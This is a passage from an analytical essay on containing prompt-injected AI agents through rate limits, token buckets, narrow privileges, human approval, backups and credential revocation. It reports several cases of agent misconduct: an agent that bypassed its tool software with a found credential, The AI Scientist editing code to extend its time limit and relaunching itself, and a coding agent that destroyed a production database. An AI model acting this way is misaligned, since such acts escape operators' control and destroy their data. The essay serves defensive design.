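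### Why the limit must be outside the model

Writing "make no more than 100 queries an hour" in an agent's standing instructions is the simplest way to limit it, but is unreliable because the model may follow an attacker's text in its context instead. Even a model that tries to comply may lose count during a long task, and it has no direct access to the queries made in other sessions. Limiting how often the company's software calls the model is also insufficient, because the model can write a short program in one reply that makes thousands of queries.

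Software that runs an agent's tool calls can count operations exactly, as long as every operation passes through it. An agent that has command-line access and finds a credential can bypass that software, as the PocketOS agent did when it sent a request directly to the cloud provider. A limit at the database or payment service is harder to avoid, because an operation has to reach the service to have any effect. Wherever the limit is, the agent must not have permission to change its settings or reset the counter.

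The same applies to automatic cut-offs. OWASP says that containment must not depend on the agent's cooperation, and lists measures such as revoking credentials and isolating the session. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), a Cloud Security Alliance article, proposes reducing an agent's autonomy when its confidence score drops below 85%, and elsewhere describes such scores as the agent's own assessment. This cut-off therefore still depends on the agent, and it may fail when the agent has accepted a false instruction, because the agent may be entirely confident about carrying it out.

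### Precedents in computer worms and automated trading

The idea of slowing a compromised program until people can respond is much older than AI agents. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that computer viruses spread far faster than people could react. He also noticed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as possible, whereas a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to the same ones. He proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

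*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes the system the two built at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol. The throttle keeps a list of five recently contacted machines, to which the computer can connect freely. When the list is full, other connections go into a queue, and the throttle releases one destination each second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

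This design combines a rate limit with an automatic cut-off, and the faster a worm works, the sooner it triggers the cut-off:

| Program | Connection attempts per second | Time until cut-off | Connections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Nimda, a real worm | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| SQLSlammer, a real worm | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

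The times roughly match a simple calculation. A worm that tries 20 new machines a second adds 20 requests to the queue while the throttle removes one, so the queue grows by 19 a second and should reach 100 after 5.3 seconds. By the same reasoning, a worm that tried only one new machine a second would never trigger the cut-off.

Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on a network of 16 machines and repeated each experiment ten times. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With three quarters throttled, Nimda reached only about half the machines in the same period and had not infected all of them after 70 minutes. With every machine throttled, it could not spread. For an agent's operator, the lesson is that limiting one route achieves little if others are open.

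The throttle delays unusual connections instead of refusing them, so a false alarm usually holds up an honest user for a second or so. Researchers who installed it on their own machines reported no problems, and in simulations it did not mistake any recorded legitimate traffic for a worm. Twycross and Williamson described these results as preliminary.

Worms were unusually well suited to throttling because their behaviour differed so clearly from normal use. The retailer's agent already works fast and contacts unfamiliar suppliers every day, and a redirected agent can do harm with a handful of ordinary-looking operations. The results are good evidence that a throttle can contain a fast program with a recognisable pattern of behaviour, but they don't establish how well one would contain an AI agent.

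The choice of what to limit may be the most transferable part of the method. Williamson's *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle* applied the method to viruses that send mail at a high rate to many different addresses. The retailer could similarly let the agent answer established suppliers freely, but allow it only a few messages an hour to new addresses and a few payments a day to new bank accounts.

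Stock markets provide a second precedent. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed preset limits, including limits on credit and order size. On 1 August 2012, after a faulty software update, the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million. No attacker was involved, and the program used only access that Knight had given it.

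According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the company had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to any control that could stop trading. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. At about 1,500 orders a second, only an automatic control could have kept the loss small. The case shows how much damage can occur when nothing enforces a limit, but it does not show how effective enforced limits are.

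### Published thresholds

Several organisations now recommend rate limits for agents, but few give numbers. Huang gives some example figures. For a read-only agent under human supervision, he suggests a maximum of 100 queries a minute and an alert when one session reads more than 10,000 records. For an unsupervised agent that searches payment systems for fraud, he suggests a maximum of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert above 50,000 customer records.

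Applied to the retailer, these figures show why it matters whether a limit counts queries or records. At 100 queries a minute and 1,000 records per query, the agent could copy all 2 million customer records in 20 minutes. The record alert would sound within about seven seconds but wouldn't stop the copying. If a person took ten minutes to respond, the agent would already have copied half the database. A hard cap of 10,000 records would have stopped the theft at 0.5% of the database. The higher limit of 100,000 queries an hour is about 28 a second, almost three times as fast as the retailer's agent can run, so it would never take effect.

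Huang's limits for agents that change things are more cautious. In his example, an agent that manages server settings first applies a change to 5% of the servers and continues only if checks succeed. It automatically reverses the change if more than 0.1% of operations fail. This limits the share of a system that an agent can alter before anyone has seen the result, which may be more useful than an hourly limit when a change takes effect immediately.

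*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a list of controls developed with GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The lowest of the list's three levels contains requirements that every organisation must adopt. These include rate limits on an agent's database operations and caps on how many queries it can send to outside systems at once. The list gives no figures for either.

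In that list, rate limits are a remedy for agents that overload a database with inefficient queries. For unintended deletion, Khoo and colleagues instead recommend withholding write access where possible, requiring human approval for destructive changes, and using storage that keeps deleted data recoverable. That division makes sense for accidents, but guarding against theft requires stricter rate limits than keeping a database responsive, because a database can easily handle 100 queries a minute while somebody uses them to steal its contents.

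### Difficult cases

Limits that count calls do not stop a single bulk deletion. Even a cap of one request a day would have allowed the PocketOS deletion. OWASP acknowledges that rate limits do not affect attacks that need only one try.

One response is to make larger operations use more tokens. If deleting a row uses one token and the bucket never holds more than 50, the agent can't delete a table of 2 million rows in one command, however long it waits. Deleting a whole storage volume could require more than *b* tokens, so the agent could never do it without a person's approval. But someone has to set these token amounts beforehand and may overlook a dangerous operation. Recoverable deletion, such as the 48-hour delay that Railway extended to requests from programs, also protects against mistakes in the amounts.

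A rate limit does not stop theft that is slow enough to stay below it. The maximum number of queries, *b* + *rT*, keeps growing until someone notices the attack. After 30 days, the retailer's token bucket would have allowed 72,050 queries, slightly more than the unlimited agent could make in two hours. A thief may need far fewer. If each query returns one record, the agent can read the records of the retailer's 200 most valuable customers in an hour and a half.

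A budget is the natural answer because it does not refill during a task. With a budget of *B* operations per task, the agent can carry out at most the smaller of *B* and *b* + *rT*. The attacker still gets a new allowance with each task, so the retailer could also cap how many different customers the agent may look up in a month.

Even a budget can't stop theft that needs very little data. Two permitted totals were enough to expose the Northmoor taxpayer, and the retailer's agent sends the supposed auditors just one list a month. Those cases need restrictions on which data the agent can combine or send.

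**Splitting the work among sub-agents** multiplies the allowance if each one gets its own bucket. Twenty sub-agents with the settings above could make 20 × 250 = 5,000 queries in two hours. Making sub-agents draw on their parent's bucket prevents this, because creating more of them then doesn't increase the total allowance. OWASP also recommends total limits across all the agents in a workflow.

A shared bucket is a little harder to build than separate ones. If two sub-agents check the bucket at the same moment and both find the last token, both queries may run. The software has to check for a token and remove it in one indivisible step, and all the machines that run sub-agents have to use the same counter.

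**Legitimate work sometimes comes in bursts.** Suppose the retailer has to make 400 payments at the end of the month, and the limit on payments has the same settings as the database limit. The first 50 payments go out at once, and the other 350 take three and a half hours. That delay may be acceptable, but it could be costly if the bank closes in two hours.

The retailer could raise the burst allowance on payment days, but a redirected agent could use the larger allowance too. It is safer to limit the increase to approved work, for example by allowing exactly 400 payments, only to the suppliers and in the amounts that the finance team has approved. The agent must not be able to grant itself the increase.

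Some agents have to act without waiting. OWASP allows exceptions where a limit would block emergency dispatch, medical triage or real-time fraud detection. Huang describes a similar agent, which responds to cyberattacks by suspending accounts and disconnecting machines within a second. If an attacker redirected it, the agent could shut down the company it protects. A cap on the share of machines it may disconnect without approval would still let it respond quickly enough to most attacks, but if the cap were too low, a large attack could spread.

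**An attacker can also use up the allowance on purpose.** Someone who sends the retailer more than 100 questions an hour, each requiring a customer lookup, can keep the token bucket almost empty all day, so honest customers have to wait for answers. The attacker doesn't need to redirect the agent, because answering these questions is its normal job.

A separate bucket for each sender would prevent one address from using the whole allowance. If each sender can trigger five lookups an hour, one address can use at most a twentieth of the refill. An attacker with twenty addresses could still use all of it, so the retailer should also reserve part of the allowance for customers and suppliers it already knows.

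This remedy conflicts with the shared bucket proposed for sub-agents. The retailer needs both a shared total that limits the damage and smaller allowances within it that stop any one source from using it all. A determined attacker may still be able to delay replies to new customers, but for a retailer that is usually a smaller loss than a stolen customer database.

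## What the two limits achieve together and what they leave

Capability minimisation determines which systems a redirected agent can reach and how much harm one operation can do there. A rate limit determines how many operations the agent can perform. Multiplying the maximum harm per operation by the number of operations gives a ceiling on the damage, which a company can calculate before anything goes wrong.

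### A ceiling on the damage

Take a single system, such as the hypothetical retailer's customer database. During the response time *T*, the token bucket lets the agent carry out at most *b* + *rT* operations there. If *v* is the greatest harm that any one permitted operation can do, the harm in that system is at most *v*(*b* + *rT*). Adding up all the systems the agent can reach gives

*H*(agent) ≤ Σ *v*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ*T*)

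where *i* stands for each system in turn. Capability minimisation removes whole systems from the sum and lowers *v* in the others, for example by letting a query return one customer instead of 1,000. Rate limits lower *b* and *r*, and faster detection lowers *T*.

The ceiling holds however persuasive the planted text is, because the formula does not depend on the model's judgement. The ceiling does depend on four conditions.

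**Software outside the model must enforce the limits.** In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe The AI Scientist, an agent that runs its own research experiments with few restrictions. When its experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

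**Nobody can reset or multiply the counters.** In another run, the same agent wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. If each copy had its own token bucket, every new copy would raise the total rate of actions allowed.

The calculated ceiling holds only if *v* is finite and known. If one overlooked operation can do far more harm than the others, the ceiling is wrong.

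**The value of *v* must include the harm that operations do in combination.** Reading a contract does no harm unless the agent then emails it to a stranger, and each of the two tax totals that exposed the Northmoor taxpayer was harmless alone. A company that judged every operation separately would set *v* close to zero for all of them. Autonomy amplification works through such combinations, so companies will probably get this condition wrong more often than the others.

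### The retailer's agent in four configurations

Suppose an attacker redirects the retailer's agent, which runs at 10 operations a second, and the retailer needs two hours to stop it. The agent needs only the customer database and email to answer customers' questions. The rate limit gives each system its own token bucket, with a burst allowance of 50 and a refill of 100 an hour.

| Configuration | Systems within reach | Operations in 2 hours | Operations in 48 hours |
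|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limit | 5 | 72,000 | 1,728,000 |
| Access cut only | 2 | 72,000 | 1,728,000 |
| Rate limits only | 5 | 1,250 | 24,250 |
| Both | 2 | 500 | 9,700 |

Cutting access alone doesn't reduce the number of operations, because the agent can perform just as many on the two remaining systems. It does reduce the kinds of harm, since the agent can no longer make a storage folder public or change a supplier's bank details, but the agent can still copy the whole customer database.

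Rate limits alone remove more than 98% of the operations but none of the kinds of harm, so one of the remaining 1,250 operations can still be a payment to the attacker. With both limits, the agent can perform 250 operations in each of two systems.

How much harm those 500 operations do depends on *v*. Limiting each query to one record instead of 1,000 cuts the number of exposed customers by a factor of 1,000, while the two limits in the table together cut the number of operations by a factor of 144.

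#### A slower response

If the attack starts on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Sunday evening, *T* is 48 hours and the agent can carry out 9,700 operations even with both limits. All but 100 of them come from the refill. With detection this slow, the retailer could keep the total at 500 only by cutting the refill to about four operations an hour in each system, which would be too slow for an agent that answers customers all day.

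#### An operation that deletes everything

Now suppose one permitted command can delete the whole customer table. The agent can then destroy 2 million records in a tenth of a second, using one token. The formula gives a ceiling of 250 × 2 million, or 500 million records, which is useless because the retailer has only 2 million. Lowering *r* or *T* doesn't help. The retailer has to lower *v* by removing the command, restricting it to single records or making the deletion reversible.

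*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a similar deletion in February 2026 at an online course platform. Its operator had asked Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent used Terraform, which creates and removes infrastructure according to a list in a file. The agent had replaced the current list with an older one that included the live course platform, so one "destroy" command removed the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots.

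Grigorev had put a new website and the course platform in the same Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. With separate setups and separate credentials, the agent could not have reached the live platform, whereas no plausible limit on commands per hour would have protected it.

### Whether the two limits are enough

Reid and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do instead of what it thinks, as companies already do with staff. An analyst may understand complex financial models but have no authority to approve large expenditures. One could extend this principle to argue that the two limits are enough, because if a company caps its possible loss at an amount it can bear, it hardly matters whether anyone deceives the agent.

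The claim is reasonable where an attack consists of many small operations, such as copying a database one record at a time. It is much weaker where the agent's real work requires dangerous access. If the retailer lets an agent make payments of up to €5,000 each, with the same token bucket as before, an attacker could make 250 payments in two hours and take €1.25 million. The retailer can tighten the limit, but any limit that allows the week's real payments also allows a theft of the same size, unless another rule restricts who receives the money.

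The claim also fails for slow theft, because *rT* grows until someone notices, and for irreversible acts, where one operation is enough to do the damage. Reid and colleagues, who don't make this claim, treat restrictions on an agent's actions as a complement to human oversight and monitoring, and warn that very tight restrictions would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

There is little experimental evidence on how well the two limits work together. Goel recommends combining least privilege with rate limiting, circuit breakers and a bounded blast radius, but his experiment did not test rate limits. The case for the combination therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic and on whether a company's software meets the four conditions.

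### Approval for irreversible operations

A company can require a person to confirm any operation that can't be undone. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggest this for decisions such as large, irreversible transfers of money in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper. They also foresaw approval fatigue.

Later evidence supports that worry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

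Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than they would in their own projects. Even so, the gap is large enough that a company shouldn't count on a tired reviewer to catch a harmful command.

People did better in a study that gave them fewer and more familiar decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those seven went ahead about 40% of the time when people judged every action, and about 46% of the time when a model did.

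Another group of participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the actions they had not asked for still went ahead. Participants had mostly chosen "ask" instead of "never", and then said yes when the agent asked. So reducing the number of requests does not by itself make people more careful. A rule that the mail agent may never change bank details would protect the retailer more than a rule that it must ask first.

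A reviewer's judgement also depends on the information in the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code is in that script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information that isn't in the action itself. If the retailer's agent asked to make a storage folder public, the reviewer would need to know that the folder held a customer list and that a stranger's email had prompted the request.

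*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers' attention is limited, so sending them every action can be less safe than sending fewer. Anthropic's figures suggest that reviewing whole plans is a better use of that attention. Its users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that people read plans. The retailer's finance team could approve one list of 400 payments instead of answering 400 requests.

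Approval makes harm less likely but doesn't reduce the maximum harm an agent can do. Even a check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands lets about one in nine through, and an agent that can keep trying variations may eventually find one that passes. Anthropic's system therefore in effect limits refused operations: after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops relying on the automated check and goes back to asking the user.

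### Undo and backups

If the retailer can reverse an operation, the harm is limited to the cost of restoring the lost data and the disruption in the meantime. This works only if someone notices the operation while it can still be reversed. A 48-hour delay on deletions, such as the one Railway introduced, protects a company that responds in two hours but may be slightly too short for one that takes the whole weekend.

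Backups need to be out of the agent's reach. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with his database, and he got the data back only because Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see. They restored it after 24 hours, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He now also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup into a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, although he notes that anyone with command-line access can turn it off. An agent with administrator rights could presumably turn it off too.

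These precautions cost money. The faster support Grigorev bought during the outage added about 10% to his cloud bill, and he also pays to store the extra copies.

The retailer could delay operations that nobody can undo. For example, it could hold the first payment to any new bank account for a day, giving the finance team time to cancel it. Abdelwahab gives similar advice for deletions: "make the destructive thing slow". The payment delay would also make honest new suppliers wait a day longer for their money.

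### Revoking access

The response time ends only when the agent can no longer act, which may be some time after a person presses "stop". Suppose the retailer ends the task but the agent's software still holds credentials that are valid for another ten minutes. Without rate limits, the agent could carry out 6,000 more operations in that time. With both limits it could carry out about 33, so the rate limits also make a slow shutdown less harmful. To end the attack at once, the services have to reject the credentials.

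Revoking everything also stops the agent's legitimate work, possibly halfway through. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is scheduling a meeting for five people and is shut down after sending only two invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. A half-finished payment run would be more serious for the retailer, because staff would have to work out which suppliers had been paid.

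A narrower response is to revoke one category of access, such as payment credentials, and let the rest of the work continue. This is less disruptive but riskier if the company has misunderstood the attack. Shavit and colleagues also want a shutdown to include any sub-agents, which might otherwise keep running with their own credentials.

They also suggest that agents stop periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. If the retailer required this every eight hours, the agent could carry out at most 1,700 operations before the next review, compared with 9,700 over the weekend. The benefit depends on the reviewer noticing the attack, and the company would have to either keep somebody on duty on Saturday night or leave the agent idle until morning.

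### What government guidance asks for

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre gives far more detail on privileges than on rate limits. It recommends that organisations:

- limit each agent to the resources, operations and period its task requires
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and let them expire when the job ends
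- check authorisation on every request, not just when the agent starts
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

The guidance advises operators to restrict an agent's use of resources with controls such as rate limits, "to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows". An appendix also lists rate limiting among the features of a secure system. The guidance gives no figures and does not specify whether to count calls, records or money, or whether sub-agents should share an allowance. Interrupting a long task also calls for a timeout rather than a rate limit.

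The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. Their examples of such actions are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning data that leaves the organisation's network. Read literally, network egress would include every email the retailer's agent sends to a supplier, and reviewers would soon be approving messages by habit. The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but their guidance has no threshold for "high-impact" and does not discuss reviewers' fatigue.

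In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Narrower privileges would help, as the guidance recommends. But the agent's job includes approving payments, so the organisation would also have to decide how much money the agent may commit in a day, which contract changes need a signature, and who must be available to refuse them.

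Some vagueness in the advice is understandable, since no single number would suit both a power company and a small business. The agencies clearly state that resilience, reversibility and risk containment should come before efficiency. They could have made this priority easier to follow by advising each organisation to estimate how much harm its agent could do before somebody stopped it.
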